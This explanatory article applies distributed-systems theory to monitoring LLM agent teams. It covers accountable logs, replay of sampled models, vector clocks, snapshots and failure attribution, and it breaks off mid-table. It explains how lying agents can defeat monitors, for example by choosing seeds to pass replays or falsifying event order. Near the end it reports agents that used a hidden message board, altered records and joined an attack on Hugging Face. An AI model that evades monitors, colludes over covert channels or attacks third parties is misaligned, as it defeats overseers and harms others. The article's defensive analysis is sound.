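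Conflicting messages can also leave agents with different numbers after filtering. Suppose six honest agents hold the numbers 20 to 25 and D is lying. D sends 0 to A and 50 to B. After removing one number from each end, A has 20 to 24 and B has 21 to 25. If each takes the middle number, A chooses 22 and B chooses 23. Both choices are within the range of the honest agents' numbers, but the agents haven't agreed. Late messages can have the same effect without a liar, because A and B may each be missing a different agent's number.

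A dishonest agent can also benefit from waiting to read the honest agents' proposals before submitting its own. With a required lead of three votes, Xu and colleagues' protocol for certifying verdicts reached a result on 64% of tasks instead of 72% when dishonest agents could do this. In an asynchronous group, D can always wait like this, because its silence looks like an ordinary delay.

DecentLLMs would need a larger change, because its evaluators can't determine from reliable broadcast when to stop waiting for another score list. Their hosts would first have to run a randomised or partially synchronous consensus protocol to agree on which lists to count.

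None of these studies tested frontier models with both late messages and lying agents that send conflicting messages. GPT-5.6-sol, the newest model in any of them, was tested only on a game without adversaries and on mathematics problems it could already solve alone. We therefore don't know how often current frontier models would agree under harder conditions.

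## Can a monitor prove which agent misbehaved?

Suppose D must send A a vote on the database version, and the vote hasn't arrived by 12:10. M can only suspect D, because the vote may still be on its way. But if D sent A a signed vote for the old version and B a signed vote for the new one in the same ballot, anyone who sees both votes can verify that D broke the rule of one vote per ballot. They don't have to trust M, and the proof holds however slow the network is.

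### Which faults leave evidence

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem*, worked out which faults the correct members of an asynchronous group can detect by exchanging signed messages. They sorted all faults into four classes.

| Class | Example | What the correct agents can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | D misreads a file but sends only messages that a correct agent could have sent | Nothing |
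| Ambiguous | D receives an impossible total and suspects only the agent that sent it | Some agent is faulty, but perhaps not the suspect |
| Omission | D never sends a vote it owes | A suspicion, which they must drop if the vote arrives |
| Commission | D signs two conflicting votes | Proof |

As an example of the ambiguous class, suppose A and B should each send C a number from 1 to 10, and C should send D the sum. If D receives 23, at least one of the other three is faulty, but D can't tell which. A better protocol would require A and B to sign their numbers and C to attach them to the sum. If one of the numbers is above 10, its sender is at fault, and if both are valid, C added them wrongly.

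Haeberlen and Kuznetsov prove that no detector can handle non-observable or ambiguous faults, because the correct agents would see the same messages in a run where the suspects are innocent. Omission and commission faults are detectable, but only under a weak definition of accuracy that lets the detector suspect the same correct agent repeatedly, as long as it withdraws each suspicion. Chandra and Toueg's eventual strong accuracy requires false suspicions to eventually stop altogether, which is too strong a requirement for an asynchronous system.

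Detecting omissions also takes more messages. In the worst case, a detector needs $f+2$ messages for every message of the original protocol to catch commission faults, and $3f+4$ to catch omissions. If all correct agents must end up with the same suspects and at least half the group may be faulty, the figure for omissions rises to $(n-1)^2$, while the figure for commission faults stays the same. For seven agents, four of which may be faulty, these three figures are 6, 16 and 36. Omissions take more messages because any late message can cause a suspicion that the whole group must adopt and then withdraw.

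### Detectors that know the protocol

Researchers first tried to extend failure detectors from crashes to lying processes. Doudou, Garbinato and colleagues (1999) studied *mute* processes, which stop sending the messages their algorithm requires but may keep sending "I am alive" messages. D is mute if its model hangs while its host keeps sending "I am alive" messages on a timer.

Even a perfect crash detector would not help A here, because D hasn't crashed and A could wait forever for D's vote. Doudou, Garbinato and Guerraoui (2005), in *Tolerating Arbitrary Failures With State Machine Replication*, conclude that the original notion of a failure detector is meaningless when processes can behave arbitrarily. Whether a process counts as mute depends on the algorithm, so a detector needs information about which messages each process is supposed to send. Their detector also needs partial synchrony,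 because a mute process is otherwise indistinguishable from a slow one.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) mentions two related efforts. Malkhi and Reiter also worked on muteness, and Kihlstrom and colleagues built a detector that suspects processes of other visible misbehaviour as well. But that detector produces no evidence and works only with algorithms in which every process relays each new message to all the others.

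M therefore needs the team to have explicit rules about which messages each agent must send. For example, if an agent that claims a task must report on it or hand it back, M can list the outstanding reports. But if the prompt only tells the agents to discuss a question until they agree, no particular message is ever due, so M can't call any agent mute.

### How PeerReview gathers proof

PeerReview is a software library that turns suspicions into proof where it can. Each agent has a signing key and keeps a log of its inputs, its outputs and all messages it sends and receives. The library links the log entries with a *hash function*, which computes a short fingerprint of any text. Finding two texts with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Entry $k$ has a sequence number $s_k$, a type $t_k$ and a content $c_k$, and its hash is

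$$h_k = H\big(h_{k-1}\,\|\,s_k\,\|\,t_k\,\|\,H(c_k)\big),$$

where $\|$ joins texts together. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing entry 15 would change every later hash. Once D has signed $h_{17}$, it is committed to everything in its log up to entry 17.

With D under review, the library works as follows:

1. When D sends A a message, D's host logs it and attaches the signed hash of the new entry. A's host logs the message with D's signature and returns an acknowledgment that contains a signed hash of its own. Afterwards, neither can deny the exchange or make up a message from the other.
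2. A forwards D's signed hashes to D's *witnesses*, a set of other agents that audit D. The witnesses ask D for the matching part of its log. If D keeps one log for A and another for B, some signed hash won't fit, and the mismatch proves that D is faulty.
3. Each witness starts a copy of the program D should be running, feeds it the logged inputs and compares the results with the logged outputs. Any difference is proof, because everyone else can repeat the comparison.
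4. If D doesn't acknowledge a message or hand over its log, the witnesses suspect it and send it a challenge. D clears itself by answering.
5. The other agents collect proofs and open challenges from the witnesses, so they eventually reach the same verdict on D.

The witnesses also extract the signed hashes that D received from other agents and send them to those agents' witnesses. Otherwise, D could cover for an accomplice by not reporting the accomplice's messages.

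Combining evidence in this way can reveal a fault that no single agent sees. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server with ten units of storage that grants five to one client and eight to another at the same time. Each client sees a proper reply, but a witness that replays the server's log finds that the server had only five units left when it granted eight.

PeerReview guarantees that a correct agent never faces a valid proof of misbehavior and never stays under suspicion forever. If an agent breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct agent, the group eventually either proves some agent faulty or suspects it permanently. That agent may be a faulty accomplice rather than the original culprit. These guarantees hold even if message delays have no upper limit, provided that messages between correct agents eventually arrive when the sender repeats them often enough.

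Proof comes only after a fault has affected a correct agent, so Haeberlen and colleagues warn that accountability isn't enough where a fault does irreversible damage, such as deleting every copy of a file. PeerReview also can't check what an agent reports about the outside world. If a faulty weather station records a light breeze as a gale, its log will still be consistent. An exposed agent must also be unable to return under a new name. Starting another copy of an LLM agent takes seconds, so only an operator should be able to issue signing keys.

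The record-keeping adds little delay compared with a model call, which takes seconds. In *TNIC*, Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt PeerReview for network cards that contain a small piece of trusted hardware. They emulated the hardware's delays in software. When a single witness audited the log after every message, the audit took about 17 microseconds, or a quarter of the total delay. For LLM agents, the slow step would be replaying the model.

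### Why one honest witness can be enough

When message delays are unbounded, a group needs at least $3f+1$ agents to reach agreement if up to $f$ of them may lie. PeerReview needs only one correct witness for each faulty agent. Assigning $f$ witnesses to every agent is enough, because if an agent is faulty, at most $f-1$ of its witnesses can be faulty too. The method therefore works even if most of the group is faulty.

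Proving that an agent misbehaved doesn't require a vote. One honest witness can find the two conflicting messages D signed, and everyone else can check the signatures without counting how many agents support the accusation. Dishonest witnesses can stay silent, but they can't forge D's signature to frame it. Choosing between database versions does require a vote, because only the number of supporters can show which version the group chose. Any two quorums therefore need an honest member in common.

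Large groups can manage with far fewer than $f$ witnesses if they accept a small risk that some agent has only faulty ones. If a share $\varphi$ of $N$ agents is faulty and the acceptable risk for the whole group is $P_f$, each agent needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln\!\big(1-(1-P_f)^{1/N}\big)}{\ln \varphi} \right\rceil$$

witnesses. With a fifth of the agents faulty and a risk of one in a million, that gives 12 witnesses in a group of 100 and 13 in a group of 1,000, instead of 20 and 200. The formula treats the witnesses' faults as independent, which is doubtful if all of them run the same host software with the same bug.

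Trusted hardware can also reduce the number of agents needed for agreement. The network cards in *TNIC* number each outgoing message and authenticate the message and number together, so D can't send A and B different messages under the same number. *TNIC* cites a proof that this, combined with a way to verify a message's origin even after it is forwarded, lets any protocol for crash faults withstand lying processes without extra members. To tolerate $f$ lying agents, the group then needs $2f+1$ agents instead of the $3f+1$ it needs with ordinary signatures alone.

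### Proof from a broken agreement

An agreement protocol can fail if more than $f$ agents lie, but its failure can identify the liars. Suppose A, B, C and D use a protocol that withstands one liar, and each decision needs three signed votes. A and B are honest, but they have decided differently:

| | Decision | Signed votes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Old version | A, C, D |
| B | New version | B, C, D |

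When A and B compare their votes, they find that C and D each signed both versions. This proves that two of the four agents misbehaved. A single liar couldn't have caused the split, because the two quorums would then have shared an honest agent, and an honest agent signs only one version.

If a group of $3f+1$ agents reaches two conflicting decisions, at least $f+1$ agents, slightly more than a third of the group, signed votes for both.

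Real protocols take several rounds, and an honest agent may vote for the old version in one round and the new one in the next. Conflicting votes from different rounds therefore don't prove misbehavior by themselves. An accountable protocol requires each agent to attach the signed messages that justify changing its vote, so an unjustified change is a provable fault. Polygraph is an accountable consensus protocol, and the blockchain design ZLB uses such proofs to expel the faulty members and repair the split.

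M could collect the votes without voting itself. It would learn nothing if the group never decided, though, and C and D can block a decision by staying silent. By contrast, the unsigned version of Bracha's reliable broadcast prevents an agent from splitting the group with conflicting statements, but it leaves no proof for an outsider.

### Can a witness replay a language model?

PeerReview's replay step requires the program to be deterministic, so that each sequence of inputs has exactly one correct output. If D's model samples its answers at random, a witness that reruns the model will probably get a different text, so a mismatch does not prove that D misbehaved.

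Some accounts make this problem sound more settled than it is. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, credits Jo and Park with a proof that random agents need new methods of verification, which no classical protocol for Byzantine faults supplies. There is no such proof in the paper by Jo and Park. It describes and tests DecentLLMs, and mentions consistent output from non-deterministic models only as a challenge for future work. (Chu's bibliography also lists the paper twice, with different authors.)

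Chu's broader conclusion that classical guarantees don't apply to LLM agents is also too strong. Reliable broadcast works for any text, however the model produced it. Determinism matters for methods such as replay, which compare the outputs of two runs of the same program.

One remedy is to log the random seed. To replay the output, a witness would also need the model's weights, the full context, the sampling settings and the exact arithmetic of the server. Chu proposes an "agent bill of materials" that would cover some of these, with hashes of the system prompt, the agent's initial memory and, where possible, the weights. Operators can't hash the weights of a closed model, so the provider would have to certify which version it served. Only the provider could run the replay, and M would have to trust the provider.

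The arithmetic is harder to reproduce because rounding varies with the server's load. Thinking Machines showed in 2025 that a server can avoid this by computing each request the same way regardless of how many others it is processing, though this slows it down. Suppose that without such a server, rounding changes one token in 10,000, and each change alters the rest of the text. A correct agent's 500-token answer would then match a rerun exactly 95% of the time, but a 20,000-token chain of reasoning would match only 14% of the time. PeerReview's guarantee that nobody can prove a correct agent guilty would no longer hold.

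A witness could check the log one token at a time, giving the model the logged text up to each point and testing whether the logged seed produces the next logged token. A rounding error would then affect only one token, so a genuine 20,000-token log would contain about two mismatches, and a log from a different model would probably contain many more. The witness would still have to choose how many mismatches to allow, so the result would be statistical evidence with an error rate.

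A dishonest host can also cheat by choosing the seed. If D's model approves a faulty change in 1% of samples, the host can try about a hundred seeds, log one that produced an approval and pass every replay. M could prevent this by sending a random seed only after D has signed the context. D could still withhold any result that didn't suit its host, and M could then suspect D but not prove that it misbehaved.

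Even perfect replay would prove only that the text came from the declared model. Replay compares the model with itself, so it repeats any mistake the model made and clears the agent. Chu describes a hypothetical customer-service agent that reads a PDF with an instruction hidden in tiny print and saves it to memory. Six weeks later, the agent retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Replaying the two sessions would show that the agent behaved exactly as its model does. The log would still let an investigator trace the instruction back to the PDF.

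### What M can still prove about LLM agents

A more practical approach is to treat the model's text as an input and replay only the host software. PeerReview separates the part of a program that witnesses check from the part they don't. The host is an ordinary program, so a witness can replay it with the logged model output and check whether it carried out the requested tool calls, applied the permissions and counted the votes correctly. If the provider signs each response, the host can't make up model output.

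Other accusations need no replay at all, only a precise rule and a signed message that breaks it.

| Accusation against D | Evidence | What M can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for two versions in one ballot | Both signed votes | Proof |
| Sent a report without a required field | The signed report | Proof |
| Asked to change a file outside its folder | The signed request to the file server | Proof |
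| Reported a test result without a receipt | The signed report | Proof that D broke the receipt rule |
| Never sent its vote | None | Suspicion |
| Chose a poor design | The code | A judgment that others may dispute |

The receipt rule is useful because it is hard to prove that something didn't happen. If D claims that the payment tests passed, M would need a complete record of D's activity to show that D never ran them. The team can instead run its tests on a separate server that signs each result, and require every report to include the signed result. If D's report lacks one, M needs only that report to show that D broke the rule. PeerReview similarly requires each log entry for a received message to include the sender's signature.

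Many coding agents run tool calls on their own machine, where no other party sees them, so a faulty host can leave a forbidden edit out of its log. If the agent has to send the request to a separate file server, the server holds a signed copy. Operators should therefore route the most sensitive tools through a separate server, even if they leave the rest local.

Deadlines can turn some omissions into provable breaches. If the rule requires votes to reach a trusted server by noon, and the server timestamps every vote, its signed record at noon shows who missed the deadline. If D missed it, the record doesn't show whether D or the network caused this, so the rule is fair only if D has some control over the delay.

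Permission rules for single calls miss what Chu calls *semantic privilege escalation*, where an agent is allowed to take each step but the steps together exceed what anyone meant to allow. For example, D may be allowed to read the customer database and to post on a public issue tracker. If D copies customer records into an issue, M finds two permitted calls. M can prove a breach only if the team had a rule about the combination, such as a ban on public posts after reading customer data. Haeberlen and colleagues likewise note that, for protocols in general, detection enforces the rules as written rather than the intent behind them.

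A valid signature shows only that someone used D's key. The model may have written the message, the host may have altered it, or another agent may have stolen the key. In the theory, all three count as faults of D, since a correct process never leaks its key. M can stop accepting D's votes on that basis, but an operator who wants to repair D has to find out which part failed.

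## Can a monitor reconstruct what happened, and in what order?

Suppose D must not deploy the payment code until B has reviewed it. B's host logs the approval at 12:03:10, and D's host logs the deployment at 12:03:12. M can verify both signatures, but the times come from two different clocks. If one of them is three seconds off, D may have deployed first. Even with perfect clocks, M couldn't tell from these entries whether the approval had reached D before D deployed.

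### Happened-before

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that needs no clocks. An event is the sending of a message, the receipt of one, or a step inside a single process, such as D's deployment. Event $a$ *happened before* event $b$, written $a \to b$, in any of these cases:

- Both belong to the same process, and $a$ came first.
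- $a$ is the sending of a message, and $b$ is its receipt.
- Some event $c$ links them, so that $a \to c$ and $c \to b$.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other, which means that neither could have influenced the other through the system's messages. Concurrent events may be hours apart.

M must therefore check whether a chain of messages leads from B's approval to D's deployment. If B told A, A told D, and D then deployed, the approval happened before the deployment. Whatever the clocks showed, if D deployed before any such message arrived, it acted without the approval.

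The relation captures possible influence, so M can't conclude that D's model paid any attention to the approval. Lamport notes that the order also depends on what counts as receiving a message, which could mean setting a bit in the computer or running the program that handles the message. With agents, the host may write B's approval to D's mailbox file while the model is in the middle of a turn. If M counts that as receipt, a deployment later in the same turn appears to follow the approval, even though the model hadn't seen the approval. M should instead count a message as received when the host adds it to the model's context.

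Lamport also assumes that the events of one process form a single sequence. A host that runs several tool calls in parallel doesn't satisfy this, so M should treat each parallel call as a separate process.

### Vector clocks

Lamport's paper also introduced *logical clocks*. Each process keeps a counter, raises it at every event and attaches it to every message it sends. A process that receives a message raises its own counter above the attached number. If $a \to b$, then $a$ has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't imply that $a \to b$. Suppose D's request for a review has number 1, and B receives it at 2 and approves at 3. Meanwhile, D runs three tests and deploys at 5. The approval has a lower number than the deployment, even though D deployed without receiving the approval.

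Mattern and Fidge developed *vector clocks* to overcome this, as a University of Washington course review explains. Each host keeps one counter for every agent and follows these rules:

1. All counters start at 0, and the host adds 1 to its own agent's counter at every event.
2. It attaches the whole list of counters to every message it sends.
3. When it receives a message, it first raises each of its counters to the attached value if that is higher, and then adds 1 to its own agent's counter.

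For two different events, $a \to b$ exactly when none of $a$'s counters is higher than the matching counter of $b$. The table applies this rule to the deployment, with counters in the order (A, B, D), omitting C because it isn't involved.

| Event | D waits for the approval | D doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| D asks B for a review | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| B receives the request | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
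| B approves and tells A | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| A receives the approval | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |
| A tells D | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| D receives A's message | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 3) |
| D deploys | (2, 2, 3) | (0, 0, 2) |

If D waits, none of the approval's counters exceeds the deployment's, so the approval happened before the deployment. If D doesn't wait, the approval has the higher counter for B and the deployment has the higher counter for D, so the two were concurrent. M needs to check only the deployment's counter for B. The approval was B's second event, so D could have known of it only if that counter is at least 2.

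A list of counters gets longer as the group grows, but even 1,200 counters take up only a few kilobytes, which is small compared with the text that models exchange.

Ordinary clocks still help if they are accurate enough. Lamport shows that an effect never gets an earlier time than its cause if

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\kappa} \leq \mu,$$

where $\epsilon$ bounds the difference between any two clocks, $\kappa$ is the largest error in their speed (about one in a million for quartz clocks), and $\mu$ is a time that every message exceeds. If every message between agents takes more than 50 milliseconds, clocks that agree to within slightly less than that are good enough. A deployment with an earlier time than the approval then can't have followed from it. A later time still doesn't show that D knew of the approval.

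### Recording the state of the whole team

M may also need to determine the state of the whole team, such as whether it is deadlocked. It can't question all the agents at the same instant, and answers from different moments can lead to a wrong conclusion.

Suppose A tells M that it is waiting for B's database migration. B then sends the migration, and A carries on. A minute later, B starts waiting for a review from A and tells M so. M now has one report that A is waiting for B and another that B is waiting for A, so it concludes that they are deadlocked, although they never were.

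M's picture lacks the migration. If M combines A's early state with B's later one, it must also include the migration as a message in transit to A. A *global state* therefore includes every agent's state and the messages in transit. It is *consistent* if it contains no effect without its cause, such as a message recorded as received but not as sent.

Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, devised an algorithm that records a consistent global state while the processes keep working. It uses special messages called markers:

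1. One agent's host records the agent's state and sends a marker to every other agent before it sends anything else.
2. When a host receives its first marker, it records its own agent's state at once and notes that no messages were in transit from that sender. It then sends markers to all the others, again before anything else.
3. For each of the other senders, the host records the messages that arrive after it has recorded its agent's state and before that sender's marker.
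4. The hosts send their records to M.

In the example, A's host records that A is waiting and sends B a marker. Before the marker arrives, B sends the migration and starts waiting for A's review. B's host then receives the marker, records that B is waiting and sends A a marker in return. The migration reaches A before this marker does, so A's host records it as in transit. M sees two waiting agents, but also the message that will release A.

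Chandy and Lamport assume that messages between two processes arrive intact and in the order sent, after an arbitrarily long but finite delay. Every process must also keep taking part. If D's host crashes, D's markers never arrive and the snapshot never finishes. The algorithm also assumes that processes share no memory, whereas agents share a repository. M can treat the repository as another process and count each read or write as an exchange of messages.

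The team may never have been in the recorded state, but it could have passed through it on the way from its actual state at the start of the snapshot to its actual state at the end. This makes snapshots well suited to detecting *stable properties*, which remain true once they become true. For example, if the snapshot shows a deadlock that nothing can break, the team is still deadlocked when the snapshot ends, and if it shows no such deadlock, there was none when the snapshot began.

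Deadlocks between LLM agents are often not stable in this sense. A might give up waiting and write the migration itself, or a timeout in the host might end the wait. Chandy and Lamport mention that a deadlock is stable only if nothing breaks it. If something can break it, M can conclude from the snapshot only that the team may have been deadlocked for a while.

The University of Washington lecture notes *Distributed Snapshots* point out that a system restored from a snapshot follows a possible course of events, which may differ from the original one. The two will almost certainly differ when the agents' models sample their output, so an investigator can't rely on restoring a snapshot to see what happened next.

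### Conditions that come and go

Suppose A and B share a $100 budget for rented servers. Each reserves $60, runs a job for a few minutes and releases the money. M has to determine whether they ever held more than $100 between them. A snapshot could easily miss the few minutes when the money was reserved.

Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, proposed that a monitor check whether a condition held by collecting all the events and examining every order in which they could have occurred, given which events happened before which others. The condition *possibly* held if at least one of these orders passes through a state where it is true. It *definitely* held if all of them do.

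| Messages between A and B | Possibly over $100 | Definitely over $100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| A releases its $60 and tells B, which only then reserves | No | No |
| Each announces its reservation and waits for the other's announcement before releasing | Yes | Yes |

Without messages, the two reservations may have overlapped or one may have followed the other, and the hosts would have logged the same events either way. The logs therefore can't show which happened, although good clocks might. In the last case, whichever agent releases its reservation first has already heard that the other holds $60, so the two reservations must have overlapped.

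The number of states to check can be enormous. If $n$ agents each log $m$ events and exchange no messages, there are $(m+1)^n$ consistent states. Four agents with 100 events each have about 104 million, and ten agents have about $10^{20}$. Messages rule out some combinations, but the number can still grow exponentially with the size of the group.

M can answer some questions with less work. For example, it can compare a few vector clocks to check whether two reservations possibly overlapped, which is true unless the release of one happened before the start of the other. Having one server grant all the reservations is simpler still. The server handles requests one at a time, so it can refuse the second $60 request, and M doesn't have to work out afterwards whether the team overspent.

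### When an agent lies about the order

So far, every host has recorded its events truthfully. Misra and Kshemkalyani (2025), in *Byzantine-tolerant detection of causality*, examined what remains possible when some processes lie. In their model, delays have no bound, every pair of processes has a channel that delivers messages in the order they were sent, and no process can impersonate another or create new processes. A correct process collects everyone's account of events and must determine which events in the system happened before a given event of its own. It makes a *false negative* if it misses a real causal link and a *false positive* if it accepts one that never existed.

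A single lying agent makes it impossible for a monitor to reliably reconstruct the order of events. Suppose B sends D a message, and D then sends one to A. D can claim that it wrote to A before it heard from B, which hides the causal link from B to A. If D did write to A first, it can claim the opposite and invent a link. In each case, the other agents may receive exactly the messages they would have received if D's account were true. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) noted that one lying agent in a chain can fabricate evidence in both directions.

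The table summarises the results for $n$ processes, of which $f$ lie.

| Communication | Errors for causal links in general | Errors for links that run through correct processes only |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages without cryptography | False negatives and false positives | None |
| Private messages with cryptography | False negatives; no false positives if $n > 3f$ | None |
| Reliable broadcast to everyone | False negatives; no false positives if $n > 3f$ | None |

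Cryptography prevents false positives for private messages only if the content doesn't matter, because one liar can send another a meaningless message that outsiders can't decrypt. The table also covers only sending and receiving messages. A liar can always hide or invent an internal step, since others may have no record of it.

Misra and Kshemkalyani call the positive result in the last column questionable in practice, because nobody can tell whether a chain runs only through correct processes. The result is still useful to M, because if A and B are honest and B wrote to A, D can't erase that link, whatever lies it tells.

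Lying makes the order of events harder to recover than crashing does. If processes can only crash, the survivors can recover the order exactly, even though FLP rules out guaranteed consensus in the same system. If processes can lie, recovering the order is harder than reaching consensus. Even if M knew that D was lying, it couldn't tell when D had received B's message.

Signed, hash-linked logs don't solve this, because they commit D only to the order it reported. If D logs a false order from the start, the hashes will match it.

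If every deployment request must include B's signed approval of that exact version, a valid request proves that the approval came first, because D can't include a signature that B hasn't made yet. A rule against deploying after a warning can't be enforced as well. If B writes "don't deploy" and D deploys anyway, D can claim that the warning arrived too late, and M can't refute this when delays have no bound. Operators should therefore prefer rules that require an agent to show permission over rules that require it to stop when told.

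As with reliable broadcast, the host's behavior matters more than the model's. M can recover the order of D's messages as long as D's host maintains the vector clock correctly.

Known limits on delay make the problem solvable. *Detecting Causality in the Presence of Byzantine Processes* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2023) replaces each process with $3t+1$ copies, of which at most $t$ may lie, and accepts a message once $t+1$ copies have sent the same one. Four agents would need sixteen copies in total to tolerate one lying copy of each agent. Their 2025 paper extends this result to partial synchrony. The correct copies of a process have to behave identically, so the method, like Castro and Liskov's protocol, suits host software better than language models.

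*Impossibility Results for Byzantine-Tolerant State Observation, Synchronization, and Graph Computation Problems* (Kshemkalyani and Misra, 2025) extends the impossibility to taking snapshots, detecting deadlocks and checking conditions such as $x + y > 10$, where $x$ and $y$ belong to different processes. In the budget example, A could claim to hold $20 when it holds $60, and B would have no record that contradicts it. Kshemkalyani and Misra conclude that systems with lying processes need something other than fully distributed algorithms for these tasks. A trusted budget server would be one alternative, because A couldn't spend money that the server hadn't granted.

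### Links outside the log

Honest agents can also leave gaps in the record. In an example from Lamport, a person enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system may place the second request first, because it has no record of the call. *Causality is Graphically Simple* (2020) explains that a system can't detect such external causes and can only approximate them with physical time. Lamport suggests using sufficiently accurate clocks or having the caller give the friend the first request's timestamp.

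LLM agents have many equivalents of the phone call. A may leave a comment in a shared file that C reads an hour later, or a user may copy text from A's session into C's. M's message log records neither link, so the vector clocks make C's work look concurrent with A's. For shared files, the hosts can record the link by storing the writer's vector clock with each change and merging it into the reader's, but they can't do this for a channel that nobody knows about.

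Ordinary software has the same problem. According to *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026), vector clocks recover the order exactly when the observer sees every event. Many tracing tools record only when a request enters or leaves a service, so some report causal links that don't exist and others miss real ones.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' activity for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. A monitor that watched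 only the permitted channels would have found no messages between these agents and classed all their work as concurrent.

The investigators faced most of the difficulties described above. They worked from reconstructed timestamps, which may contain small errors. Their data omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the agents had used other, less important boards. Agents had also altered some of the records. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Until their third visit to OpenAI, the investigators mistook an agent's name for the name of a project phase. They never learned why many agents from two separate batches stopped at the same point on 12 July.

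The investigators could still answer broad questions. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack soon joined it. Small timestamp errors hardly affect such a figure. The investigators also traced assignments through chains of agents and found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with one particular agent. Such links are enough to show how one agent's decisions could affect many others. The investigators would have needed much better records to establish which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

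### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

When a team fails at its task, an operator wants to know which agent made the crucial mistake and when. Researchers call this problem *failure attribution*. In the usual set-up, a program or model receives the transcript of a failed run and names one agent and one step.

Many studies look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) writes this as

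$$(i^*, t^*) = \underset{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}=1}{\arg\min}\ t,$$

where $\Delta_{i,t}$ is 1 if correcting agent $i$'s action at step $t$ would turn the failure into a success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails.

Different agents can be at fault under these definitions. Suppose A gives a database column the wrong type at step 5. D reviews the column at step 20 but misses the mistake, and nobody checks the column again. A is at fault under the first definition, because correcting step 5 would have prevented the failure. Under the second, D is at fault, because failure became inevitable only when D missed the last chance to catch the mistake at step 20.

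Studies usually report two scores, defined in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). *Step accuracy* is the share of runs in which the method names the right step. *Agent accuracy* only requires the named step to be one taken by the right agent, so a method can score well on it while missing the actual mistake.

A widely used benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with its decisive step. The runs came from two agent systems built on GPT-4o, as described in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). When Zhang and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), their best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Newer methods do better. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores steps with a small dedicated model instead of using a language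 model to reason about the whole transcript. It found the faulty step more often than the methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

*DCFA* (2026) reports that existing attribution methods get worse as transcripts grow, and it tries to counter this by mapping which steps depend on which others before looking for the mistake. The runs in Who&When come from an older model, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to find than those of current agents. M can use attribution to suggest where a person should look first, but attribution is too unreliable to justify removing an agent.

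Attribution also becomes harder to define when agents work at the same time. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) both assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so every transcript has a single order. In an asynchronous team, agents A and C may make separate, concurrent mistakes, and correcting either one might have saved the run. Neither mistake is the earliest in the happened-before order, but a log sorted by time would still put one first, perhaps only because one host's clock was slow.

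If each mistake was enough to ruin the run, correcting only one wouldn't have saved it, so no mistake is decisive under the first definition. *ASCon* (2026) partly addresses this by allowing several faulty agents, each with several faulty steps, though it still numbers all the steps in one sequence. With vector clocks, M could list every mistake that no earlier mistake could have influenced. In this example, it would name both A and C.

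## What can monitors safely do when their suspicions may be wrong?

If M crashes, nothing monitors the team, so an operator may prefer several monitors, such as one on each agent's machine. Each monitor observes only part of what happens. The monitors can share their observations, but any of them may crash, so none can safely wait for another. FLP also implies that they can't be guaranteed to agree on a verdict. Each monitor therefore reports its own verdict, and an operator or a program has to interpret the verdicts together.

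### Why "yes" and "no" aren't enough

In *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014) asked how many different verdicts such monitors need. In their model, each monitor writes what it knows to a shared memory and reads what the others have written so far. Any number of monitors may crash. The only requirement is a fixed rule that determines from the verdicts whether the observed state is correct. The rule may count how often each verdict occurs, but it ignores which monitor gave it.

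One of their examples is the choice of a leader. Say a team has lost its lead, and each monitor can observe only whom its own agent now follows. The state is correct if all the agents whose monitors have reported follow the same lead, and that lead is one of those agents. Suppose that A follows B, while B and C each follow themselves.

With only two verdicts available, A's monitor must give "no" if it is the only one to report, because B hasn't reported. If only B's monitor or only C's reports, it must give "yes".

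When A's and B's monitors both report, there are four possible views:

1. A's monitor has seen only its own report.
2. B's monitor has seen both reports.
3. A's monitor has seen both reports.
4. B's monitor has seen only its own report.

Each view can occur in the same run as the next one on the list. A monitor with the first view reports "no" and a monitor with the last reports "yes", so somewhere on the list two neighbouring views must lead to different verdicts. In a run where both occur, the monitors report one "no" and one "yes", and the rule must count this as correct because A and B both follow B. The same argument applied to A and C produces the same pair of verdicts, but the rule must count it as incorrect because A and C follow different leads. No rule can count the same pair as both correct and incorrect, and further rounds of communication lengthen the list without removing the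 conflict.

A third verdict solves the problem. A monitor outputs "green" if all the reports it has seen name the same lead and that lead has reported. It outputs "orange" if they name the same lead but the lead hasn't reported, and "red" if they name different leads. The state is correct if there is at least one "green" and no "red". The table gives the verdict of A's monitor first.

| | A and B report (correct) | A and C report (incorrect) |
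|---|---|---|
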